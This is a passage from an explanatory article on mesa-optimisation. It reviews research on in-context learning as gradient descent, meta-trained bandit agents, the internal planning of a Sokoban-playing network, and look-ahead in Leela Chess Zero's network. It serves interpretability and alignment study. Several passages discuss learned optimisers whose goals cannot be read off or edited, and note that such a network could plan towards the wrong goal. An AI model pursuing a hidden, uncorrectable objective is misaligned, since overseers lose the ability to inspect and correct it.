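Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, the step size is 0.2 and W starts at 0. The errors are 2 and 4, so W rises by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, and the prediction goes from 0 to 3. The errors are now 1 and 2, so the second step adds 0.1 × (1 × 1 + 2 × 2) = 0.5. W becomes 1.5 and the prediction becomes 4.5. Each step halves the distance between W and 2, so W approaches 2 and the prediction approaches 6.

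The attention layer makes the same predictions without computing W explicitly. Each example's key is its x, its value is its current error, and the query is the new input. Multiplying each key by the query gives 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. The layer multiplies these by the errors and adds the results to get 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, then scales by 0.1 to get 3, the same prediction as after one step. It also subtracts its prediction for each example from that example's y, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer of the same kind performs the equivalent of a second step, adding 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 for a total of 4.5.

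### What small trained networks do

Training might have found a very different solution from those hand-chosen weights. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a single linear attention layer on a stream of random tasks, each with ten examples of a new linear function. The trained layer predicted as accurately as one step of gradient descent with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights matched the hand-chosen ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights worked equally well.

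The two also failed in the same way when the inputs were larger than in training, because the step was then too large. If the pairs in the worked example are changed to (2, 4) and (4, 8), the right answer is still W = 2, but with a step of 0.2, W jumps from 0 to 4, then back to 0, and never settles.

The match with gradient descent was looser in more realistic networks. Trained networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. They behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, which speeds up the descent. Agreement was worse with softmax attention. When x and y arrived as separate tokens, a two-layer network performed only one step, apparently because it used the first layer to pair them up.

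All these networks were trained on tasks that required learning from examples, so it is not very surprising that they learned to do it. A follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), trained networks only to predict the next item in sequences from simulated systems that change over time. A single linear layer again learned an almost exact gradient step. In standard seven-layer transformers, the error fell with longer input almost exactly as it did for seven steps of an optimiser the researchers had derived by hand. The agreement is more convincing because they had tuned that optimiser to predict well rather than to imitate the network. They call the learned mechanism a mesa-optimiser.

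Even in simple cases, training does not always produce a network that performs gradient descent in its forward pass. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) gives a condition under which a one-layer linear network learns to do this, and finds that when the condition does not hold, the network does not in general perform plain gradient descent.

### Do language models learn this way?

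Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, looked for the same mechanism in LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. Their best argument is that shuffling the examples in a prompt changes a language model's answers but wouldn't change a gradient step, which averages over all the examples. The model therefore can't be doing exactly this kind of gradient descent.

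They also point out that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model of this size, while the real matrices have far fewer zeros. This is weaker evidence, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, and matrices with few zeros can have the same products.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites another finding against the theory: transformers trained to solve least-squares problems in context fail when the prompts differ from those in training. A true least-squares algorithm would still work on such prompts, but a few gradient steps of fixed size would fail, as the example with larger inputs shows. The finding therefore counts against true least squares but not against the whole family of optimisation algorithms.

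Gradient descent is one of several competing explanations of in-context learning. *The Alchemy of Thought* (2026) finds that in-context learning resembles both gradient descent and a nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar examples. *When Context Sticks* (2026) describes work in which larger language models relied mainly on a few attention components that carry a compact representation of the task. Such a model could recognise "translate into French" as a task it learned in training, without fitting anything new. In his thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), Kirsch reports that as training becomes more varied, transformers can progress from memorising, to identifying which known task they have been given, to learning new kinds of task.

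A mathematical equivalence can't show which of these a model does. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that running a transformer block on a prompt gives the same output as changing the block's weights in a particular way and omitting the prompt, but the computer never makes that change. The evidence for gradient descent in small networks is stronger because it includes a match in the weights, although nobody has found a comparable match in a large language model.

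### Agents that learn to learn from reward

Networks can also learn from reward with their weights frozen. Wang and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks on *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among levers that give rewards with different, unknown probabilities. The probabilities changed with each new problem, and the network received its previous action and reward as inputs. It learned to try the levers and then settle on the better one. This is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), slow model-free learning in the weights produces an agent whose activity carries out a second, faster learning process. The agent in gwern's objection to Turner, which switches levers when the reward moves, is of this type.

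Wang and colleagues suggested that the brain's prefrontal cortex works similarly, with dopamine training a network that then learns by itself. The introduction cites an experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, that is consistent with this idea. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in the connections between neurons, while learning within a session depended on the neurons' ongoing activity.

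These agents can learn almost as well as a *Bayes-optimal* agent, which starts with the correct probabilities for the kinds of problem it may face, updates them perfectly after each observation, and chooses the actions that earn the most on average. It takes into account that trying an unfamiliar lever provides information. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent networks with this ideal on ten prediction tasks and four two-lever bandits, and found their behaviour "virtually indistinguishable" from it.

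They also compared the internal states of the networks and the optimal agents. From a network's state, they could reconstruct the optimal agent's state and what that agent would do. Reconstructing a network's state from the optimal agent's worked less well, probably because the networks kept details they didn't need. For example, an optimal predictor of coin tosses is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network's state may also depend on the order.

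### Why optimal behaviour does not imply search

Choosing well between two levers seems to require foresight, since an agent has to weigh what it would earn now against what it might learn. The agent could search through possible sequences of wins and losses when it chooses, or someone could do that search beforehand and store the results.

In the simplest bandit, each lever pays 1 or 0, and the agent only needs to remember the number of wins and losses for each lever. If every payout probability is equally likely at the start, a lever with s wins and f losses has an expected payout of (s + 1) / (s + f + 2) on the next pull. This is 7/12, or about 0.58, for a lever with 6 wins in 10 pulls, and 0.5 for an untried lever. The untried lever may still be the better choice, because if it turns out to be good the agent can keep using it.

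A lever's *Gittins index* combines its expected payout with this value of learning. The index depends only on the lever's own wins and losses, so it can be computed in advance for every combination. In an episode of 20 pulls, a lever has at most 19 results before the last choice, which makes 210 combinations. An agent with a table of these indices only has to count each lever's wins and losses, look up the two indices and choose the lever with the larger one. Mikulik and colleagues used precomputed indices of this kind for the optimal agent.

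A network that matches the optimal agent may have learned an approximation to the table, which would be amortised optimisation. The comparison of internal states doesn't rule this out, because it shows that the network tracks the relevant facts but doesn't show how it uses them to choose an action. Wang and colleagues also found that a network trained this way showed the planner's pattern in the two-step task. That network could have learned a rule such as "after a win on the pink screen, choose the symbol that usually leads there" without simulating where either symbol leads.

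### In-context reinforcement learning in transformers

Mazes are a harder test because the number of possible layouts and goals quickly grows too large for a lookup table. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a small transformer on many mazes. Given a record of another agent's exploration, including where the reward was, it learned to predict the best next move from any starting place. In new grid mazes whose squares all looked unfamiliar, it performed nearly optimally after the record had shown the reward once. It found shortcuts not in the record in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

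The network's method fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. It used the maze's structure, but it computed some useful intermediate results in advance, while reading the record, and stored them with its memories to use when it had to choose. A practised player of the two-step task might do something similar by updating the values of A and B immediately after a win.

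In *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026), a transformer solved problems outside its training set in far fewer episodes than Q-learning or a standard model-based algorithm. Those algorithms start with no prior knowledge, whereas the transformer had learned during training what such problems tend to be like. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) presents evidence that a 15-layer transformer with softmax attention refines its value estimates as it processes its input, much as temporal-difference learning does.

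Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested an ordinary language model, with no special training for learning new tasks without weight changes. They repeatedly showed the model its earlier answers, each with a numerical score, and asked it to try again. The answers improved, and the researchers concluded that the model was optimising the scores. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, prove that attention can combine scored examples much as REINFORCE does, if the weights have a particular form.

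If the model were optimising the scores, false scores should make its attempts worse. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by reversing the scores, replacing them with random numbers or deleting them. The model still improved by almost the same amount over repeated attempts. In a more controlled test, they gave each of six models a fixed set of five earlier attempts at a programming problem. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 cases, but true scores worked better than both random and reversed scores in only 14 of those 147.

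The models mostly imitated the programs in their prompts. Showing one model earlier programs raised how often it reproduced one of them from 16% to 34%. Including true scores made it copy good programs more and bad ones less, as reinforcement learning would, but this effect was at most about 14% as large as the effect of showing the program at all. Moving the best program to the end of the prompt had a much larger effect than its score did.

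This is good evidence that a model can improve over repeated attempts without pursuing reward. Kwon and colleagues did not test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to learn from reward in context, and the scores might influence both kinds of model more.

### Is this mesa-optimisation?

Some researchers regard the gradient-descent results as literal mesa-optimisation, because training produced a network that runs a recognised optimisation algorithm without anyone programming it to. On this view, it does not matter that the algorithm only fits a line. Gradient descent is an optimiser when engineers use it to train a network, so it should also count as one when it runs inside the network.

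Critics answer that the attention layer has no explicitly represented objective, which the definition requires. Without some such requirement, even a bottle cap would count as an optimiser. The layer computes one fixed formula, which happens to be the gradient of squared error. To make it minimise the absolute size of the errors instead, an experimenter would have to replace the mechanism, because each example's effect on W would have to depend on the sign of its error but not the size, and a linear layer can't compute that. In a chess program, by contrast, one can change the scores and keep the search.

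This criticism seems right about the single layer, though the boundary is not sharp. A network that switched between squared and absolute error depending on its prompt would come closer to having an objective that one could change.

A second criticism is that the network does not choose its output for its effect on the world. Its internal objective measures only how well a line fits some numbers. Most of the concern about mesa-optimisers is about systems that do choose outputs for their effects. The result still counters one sceptical argument, that training would be unlikely to produce an internal optimisation algorithm because simpler solutions are available. It provides little evidence about whether training tends to produce algorithms that plan actions.

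The bandit agents do act to get reward, but critics find their behaviour unsurprising for another reason. When the payouts are unknown, any good policy must take past rewards into account, so successful training was bound to produce behaviour that looks like learning. This behaviour is almost no evidence about whether the network searches. The strongest evidence of an internal optimisation algorithm therefore comes from networks that only predict, while the networks that pursue reward might be using stored answers.

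### The four questions

The attention layer does not compare options, because gradient descent improves a single solution by following the slope of the error. The bandit agents must favour one lever over another, but they could do this by comparing two stored numbers. Fang and Rajan's maze network combines stored results with some computation when it chooses, and it is not clear whether that computation includes comparing routes.

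In the regression networks, the errors on the examples determine each correction, but no part of the network adds those errors up into a total score. The bandit networks contain enough information to score each lever, but it is unknown whether they compute such scores.

The objective is fixed in the sense that the weights are frozen. A regression network reduces squared error on every prompt, even though each prompt requires fitting a different line. Training determines the objective. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) reports that changing the training procedure produces agents that are sensitive to risk, or that act differently when they detect that they lack knowledge, instead of simply maximising average reward.

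More internal steps clearly help in regression. In the worked example, the second step reduces the prediction's error from 3 to 1.5, and trained transformers with seven layers predict better than those with three. The agents' advantage over Q-learning comes both from computing when they choose an action and from earlier training on thousands of similar problems, and these experiments do not separate the two.

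## The Sokoban agent: planning learned from reward alone

The bandit agents may only have looked up stored answers. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban gives much better evidence that an agent trained on reward can plan its moves, because researchers have found plans inside the network, edited them and traced much of how they form.

### A game where mistakes are permanent

In Sokoban, the player moves around a grid one square at a time and has to push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner is stuck and a box against a wall can only slide along it. Pushing a box into a corner that isn't a target, or against a wall with no target along it, makes the level unsolvable, although the player may not run into trouble until twenty moves later.

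Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10 × 10 board that included a wall around the edge. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, which gives it nine layers of computation.

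The training was model-free. As with the coin agent, an actor chose the moves and a critic estimated future reward. Most of the research below uses a later version, in which the agent got +1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step.

The original network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, while a network with a built-in ability to simulate sequences of moves solved 84%. The original network's grid-shaped memory helped, since a similar network without it solved only 74%.

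### Buying time to think

Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They argued that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better when it has more time. To test whether extra time helped, they kept the agent still at the start of each level for up to ten steps while its network kept running. It then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. The network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

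Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the agent and found that six extra steps raised the solve rate by 4.7%. The benefit was greatest on levels with long solutions. The agent solved some levels only with the extra time. Without the extra time, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early and blocked the rest of the solution. The solve rate dropped slightly beyond 16 extra steps.

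The agent also gained extra time by walking in circles. It often began a level by walking in a small circle without touching a box, even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and the circle left the puzzle unchanged. When the researchers gave the agent six free steps to think, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents replaced much of their circling with standing still, as one would expect if the purpose was to delay.

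Extra computation could help even if the network doesn't plan, because it might need more passes to recognise a complicated position. Researchers had to look inside the network to rule that out.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on each square's activations. One predicted whether the player would step onto the square later, and from which side. The other predicted whether the player would push a box off the square, and in which direction. The predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board.

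These routes improved as the network ran. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, which gave the network 15 more passes, the arrows became steadily better predictions of what it went on to do. Sometimes a route first ran through an obstacle and then changed to go round it, or two boxes swapped targets. The routes also adapted when walls appeared or vanished during play.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short path and a long one. They steered the activations to mark the short path as unused and the start of the long path as used. Depending on the layer, the agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of levels for walking and 4% to 32% for boxes.

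They also compared versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately probes could read a version's plans, the more that version tended to gain from extra time.

### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, a later paper from Taufeeque's group, goes beyond probes and explains much of the mechanism. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers inspected all of them and found that 59, which they call *path channels*, store future movements. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that when a box is there, the agent will push it right.

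The network updates these values with *kernels*, small grids of weights that compute a square's new value from the old values on and around it. The same weights apply everywhere on the board. One kernel copies "right" values one square to the right, where a box moving right would arrive, and this extends a route forward from the box. Another copies them one square to the left, which extends a route back from the target. Other kernels pass values between directions, which allows a route to turn. These kernels are weaker, so a route usually goes straight until something blocks it.

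These kernels encode where each push takes a box, so they contain part of a model of the game. The agent learned this part from reward alone.

In a simplified example, a box, a wall and a target stand in a row, and the only way round the wall is underneath.

| A: box | W: wall | T: target |
|---|---|---|
| D: floor | E: floor | F: floor |

The player has to push the box down from A, right from D, right from E and up from F. The network finds this route as follows:

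1. It raises the values for "right" and "down" at A, where the box is. It also raises "up" at F, because a push up from there would put a box on the target.
2. The route from the box grows forward. "Down" at A leads to D, where a turning kernel raises "right", and "right" then spreads to E.
3. The route from the target grows backward. A box has to reach F before the player can push it up, so "up" at F raises "right" at E. The two routes now join.
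4. Meanwhile, "right" at A leads into the wall. The network puts a negative value on the wall square, and the kernels carry it back to A, where it weakens "right".
5. Values for different directions on the same square suppress each other. "Down" is now the stronger one at A, so it wins.
6. Other channels work out how the player can reach the square above A and pick its next step. After each push, the new view of the board cancels the part of the route that is complete.

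On one 20 × 20 level, the network planned a route backwards from the target. The route passed a fork, turned at one wall and ran into a second. Negative values then spread back along this branch, and the network extended the other branch until it met the route planned from the box. When the researchers changed the negative values around the second wall to positive ones, the network planned a route through the wall.

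Some path channels specialise in moves more than about ten steps away. They let the network store two different pushes from the same square, one for now and one for later. Directions compete only in the channels for nearer moves, so this competition does not delete the later push.

### Erasing and editing the plan

To check their channel labels, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute what it could from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6% when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37. The larger number of path channels explains little of this gap, because erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

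They also edited the box and agent channels to redirect the agent's next action, and succeeded in 88.1% of cases. This figure is a best case, because an edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative actions. Editing the box channels alone succeeded in 86.3% of cases.

The researchers also tested the explanation by using it to repair a failure. On boards much bigger than those in training, routes faded after 10 or 15 squares and never joined up. If the kernels build the routes, strengthening the kernels should help. The main text of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that multiplying them by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level, which has 16 times the area of a training board. The appendix says 1.2 worked and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4. Either way, a modest increase helped, though too large an increase made planning unstable. The researchers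 also had to replace the network's final stage, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with a simpler one that reads the next action from the memory.

The network's success on the larger board is hard to explain if it had only stored responses to familiar positions. A procedure that extends routes square by square would be expected to work there.

Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and kernels, and most showed the same clear pattern of competition. However, they all had the same design and were trained on the same game. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a network without recurrence and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but nobody has traced the mechanism in those cases in the same detail.

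The explanation of the Sokoban network is also incomplete, because it doesn't cover how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Occasionally the agent puts one box on a target, takes it off to make way for a second, and repeats this indefinitely.

### Does it have an objective of its own?

Taufeeque's group concludes from this network that "agentic mesa-optimizers exist", meaning mesa-optimisers that act in an environment. They had already called it a mesa-optimiser in a blog post, *Pacing Outside the Box*, before they knew how it worked. A reader objected that Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search through possible options, and asked for evidence that the network was searching.

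Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. At the time, they concluded with low confidence that the network did not do this, because they had found no sign of several plans at once and no separate value for each plan.

Later work on the mechanism partly resolves that doubt. In a level with two equally good routes, the network represents both, and the slightly stronger representation then suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the competing directions, both routes stayed active. So the network holds alternatives and selects among them, at least for parts of a plan.

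It is less clear that the agent evaluates its plans against an objective. The researchers point out that values in the path channels behave somewhat like the Q-values of Q-learning, since targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the network picks the higher one. But these values don't measure expected reward. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The agent took the longer route, even though every step reduces the reward by 0.1. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, the agent took the shorter one.

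The network therefore does not use length when it compares routes. It usually takes short routes because they usually join up first. The critic estimates future reward very accurately, probably by counting the squares on the current route, but it produces one number for the whole position and does not choose between routes.

The Sokoban network has no known part that one could edit to change its goal, whereas one can reverse the scores in a chess program. Editing the network's representation of a target's location would probably send boxes to a different square, but, like moving the cheese inside the maze agent, this would leave the goal itself the same. To make the network prefer long routes or keep boxes away from targets, one would have to alter the kernels that do the planning.

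The goal is partly separable from the planning, however. The kernels that extend routes work the same way wherever the targets are. If someone rewired the input so that another kind of square started the backward routes, the same kernels might well plan paths to it. The network would then have an adjustable goal, but only of the narrow kind "connect boxes to marked squares". *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, an earlier project that led to the Sokoban work, reached a similar conclusion about a simpler network. That network could connect any two points in a maze and was "technically a learned optimizer", but it could pursue only a very limited range of goals.

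There is strong evidence that the Sokoban agent plans but only weak evidence that it has a separate objective, so whether to call it a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the group's own conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, calls the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" but credits it with only "sort of a value function". A network like this could still be dangerous in a more serious setting, because it can plan competently towards the wrong goal whether or not that goal is stored separately. But nobody could find out what it was pursuing by reading off an objective, or correct it by editing one.

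### Foraging agents that seem to plan

A Sokoban player sees the whole board. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that see only the 9 × 11 squares around them in a world of 96 × 96. Each agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its reward depends on how many of four quantities (health, food, water and energy) are above half their maximum.

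The trained agents explored a new world in widening loops, then returned directly to places where they had found food. They preferred to revisit places where they had seen more prey and had eaten less often, and avoided places where they had met more predators. The researchers could use an agent's recurrent state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps later more accurately than chance.

This is much weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results. An agent that has learned to head back to a remembered lake when thirsty has a predictable future position, even if it never considers going anywhere else. The researchers also did not edit the predicted positions to see whether the agent changed course.

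Reward alone did not produce these representations either, because the researchers had also trained the network to report its own position. Without that training, they could not decode positions better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds. The foraging results are good evidence that model-free training can produce flexible use of memory, but they do not show that the agents compare possible futures.

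### When does thinking pay?

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study why training on reward would ever encourage thinking if thinking earns no reward and changes nothing in the world. They use a mathematical model called the *thought MDP*. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem, with situations, actions, rewards and a discount γ. The thought MDP adds a thought state τ, which affects what the agent does next, and thought actions, which change τ but earn no reward and leave the world unchanged.

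They first prove that the best possible policy never thinks, because it could immediately take whatever action it would take after thinking and get the reward sooner. So thinking is useful only to an agent whose policy is still imperfect.

They then ask when learning would introduce a thought action. Suppose the agent is in situation s with thought state τ, and thinking would change τ to τ′. Thinking delays everything by one step, so it is worth γ V(s, τ′). Learning selects it only if this is more than the agent expects from any ordinary action, which requires

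V(s, τ′) > V(s, τ)

In other words, the agent must already behave better in the new thought state than in the old one.

In a simple example, an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a reward of 1 at the right-hand end. In thought state τ it always walks left, and in τ′ it always walks right. With γ = 0.9, walking right from the start is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Thinking first, which means spending a step to switch to τ′, is worth 0.9 × 0.66, or about 0.59. Taking one step right while staying in τ is worth nothing, because the agent would then turn round and walk left again. The first round of learning therefore teaches the agent to think. Later rounds teach it to walk right even in τ, after which thinking only wastes a step. In Hanna and Corrado's version of this example, the agent had stopped thinking after ten rounds.

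Whether an agent learns to think therefore depends heavily on what it can already do. If every thought state leads to equally poor behaviour, thinking earns no extra reward, so learning does not reinforce it. Language models start with many useful ways of continuing a text, so they are much better placed to learn to think than a network with random weights.

Hanna and Corrado contrast their model, in which thinking is an action the policy selects, with the Sokoban network, which plans within the policy's own computation. The agent's circling comes closer to a thought action, since it incurs a penalty and leaves the puzzle unchanged but gives the network time to improve its plan. Their theorem does not strictly apply, because it assumes that rewards are never negative. But the same condition seems to hold, because circling is worth the penalty only if the network can already use extra time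 to improve its plan.

### The four questions

The Sokoban agent compares options before it acts, in the sense that competing routes grow in its memory and suppress each other. The competition is mostly local, between directions on the same square. Nobody has shown that the agent compares the outcomes of complete plans.

The strength of a route's values determines whether the agent selects it over other routes, so the agent does rank its options internally. That strength depends on whether and how soon the route connects to a target. Nothing in it corresponds directly to the training reward's penalty for each step.

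The agent uses the same process on every level, but the results are less consistent than one would expect from a fixed objective. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes which plan the agent chooses, for no apparent reason.

The 4.7% gain measures only the benefit of extra time, since the agent already plans during its normal nine layers of computation. The 57.6% loss from erasing the path channels is a better measure of how much it relies on stored plans, although some of that loss may come from disrupting the network in other ways. A conventional search can still solve more levels if given more time. On the hardest set of levels, a larger version of the network solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network of the same family solved 94% in 10 hours.

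## The chess network: look-ahead that does not always decide the move

Unlike the Sokoban agent, which learned to plan without a search to copy, the network in Leela Chess Zero learns by imitating a search. Leela is a freely available chess engine that follows the AlphaZero design. Researchers have found that its network looks several moves ahead even without the search, but that in thousands of puzzles its earlier layers rank the winning move first and its final output does not.

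### A search program and the network that imitates it

Leela has two parts. The first is a tree search that people wrote, like the one in Braun's program. It scores checkmates exactly and, when its budget runs out, plays the move it has visited most.

The second part is a transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. In one pass over a position, it produces two main outputs. The *policy head* gives a probability for every legal move, which helps the search choose which moves to explore first. The *value head* estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, which the search uses to score the positions it reaches. Most of the experiments below study the network without the search. On its own, the network plays the move with the highest probability and is several hundred rating points weaker than the full engine.

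The network learns from games that the engine plays against itself. Suppose the search makes 100 visits in some position: 70 to a knight move, 20 to a queen move and 10 to a pawn move. The policy head's target is then 70%, 20% and 10%, and its loss is

loss = −Σ target(a) · log policy(a)

If the network gives the three moves 30%, 50% and 20%, the loss is 1.14. The lowest possible loss is 0.80, which the network reaches by matching the target exactly. The value head learns to predict the results of the games.

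The policy head therefore amortises a direct optimiser. It might do this by storing responses to a huge variety of positions, or by learning to look ahead a little, which would help it predict what a search will find. The loss depends only on the probabilities it outputs, so training favours whichever method predicts the search better.

### Evidence of look-ahead

The transformer treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own activations in every layer. The policy head scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed that the network might also represent future moves on the squares those moves involve.

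The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line, and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a much smaller network did not. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, the rook move is the third.

Their first experiment used a form of activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move for Leela's network but barely affected the small network. They then ran Leela's network on the original board and replaced the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. They measured how much this changed the log-odds of the right move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela's network gave that move.

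In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands cut the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The square where the first move lands and the changed square also matter, as expected. Patching whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle cut the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

The second experiment concerned attention *heads*, the mechanisms that move information between squares. Each layer of this network has 24. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square where the third move lands to the square where the first move lands, and so from a future move to the present decision. Setting this one connection to zero cut the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

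Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. Jenner and colleagues took the heads that matched the piece making the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. In the rook example, this would hide what the rook attacks once it reaches h4. Blocking these heads cut the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not yet reached.

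A probe on the network's activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

These experiments followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they could not show whether the network compares lines.

### How far and how widely the network looks

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were poor, though still better than on a random network. The layer-12 head also carried information back from the fifth move.

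How the network looks ahead depends on the kind of tactic. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures a piece on the square it has just moved to, as after the knight sacrifice on g6. It also matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while a second head in the same layer has a larger effect in other lines. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little direct effect, although probes could read those replies. Such a small effect would be odd for a full search, which has to consider what the opponent might do, but the replies in these puzzles are mostly forced, so there may be little to consider.

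Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, each leading to a different third move. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This could happen because the network compares the two lines. It could also happen if the network scores each line separately, because the move probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering one move's score raises the other's probability.

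*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that a newer Leela network scores moves separately. The researchers approximated every layer with sparse features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, and listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two lists overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network strongly favoured one move. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other. The network seems to develop its candidate moves largely in parallel. When the policy head turns their scores into probabilities, a higher score for one move lowers the probability of the others, but it is unclear how much the moves interact before that.

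### Correct moves that disappear

If the network looks ahead, one might expect it to play what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested this by reading a ranking of moves from every layer. They removed the contributions of all later layers and passed what remained to the policy head, a technique known as the *logit lens*. The rankings improve with depth. A player that follows the ranking after layer 5 has a rating of 993, and one that follows layer 10 has 1082. The rating then climbs to 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. (The layers run from 0 to 14.)

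The network often ranked the right move first in an earlier layer but ranked a different move first in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such cases among Lichess puzzles that were hard for a small network. They counted only puzzles in which the full network, given the correct first move, assigned more than 50% probability to each of the player's remaining moves, so it could finish these lines even though it did not start them. It solved 23,601 puzzles that were otherwise selected in the same way.

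Nearly half of the 8,648 solutions end in checkmate, and 87% involve a sacrifice. The right move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

Look-ahead works much as usual in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments, the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and the layer-12 head again carried information back from it. Probe accuracy for the third move reached 79%, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In one mate in two, the right move had a probability of 88% after layer 12 but only 5.8% in the final output. Cutting the single look-ahead connection lowered the final probability to 1.0%, so most of the remaining support for the move depended on looking ahead.

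### One puzzle, layer by layer

In another of these puzzles, White has a rook on g3, between White's queen on f2 and Black's queen on h4. If the rook captures on g7, it gives check and opens the line between the queens. Black takes the rook, and White takes Black's queen. The table shows the probability of the rook capture and two alternatives at different depths.

| Ranking read from | Rook takes g7 (wins) | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
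|---|---|---|---|
| Input, before layer 0 | 3% | 11% | 0.3% |
| Layer 0 | 53% | 27% | 0.1% |
| Layer 1 | 35% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Layer 5 | 64% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Layer 10 | 83% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 81% | 8% | 6% |
| Layer 13 | 51% | 2% | 30% |
| Final output | 32% | 0.3% | 53% |

The first few layers favour the two captures. Support for taking on a7, a mistake that lets Black capture the rook on g3, fades in the later layers. Then the king move, which had almost no support until layer 11, overtakes the winning rook capture. According to Stockfish, White is about six pawns ahead after the rook capture and about two and a half behind after the king move.

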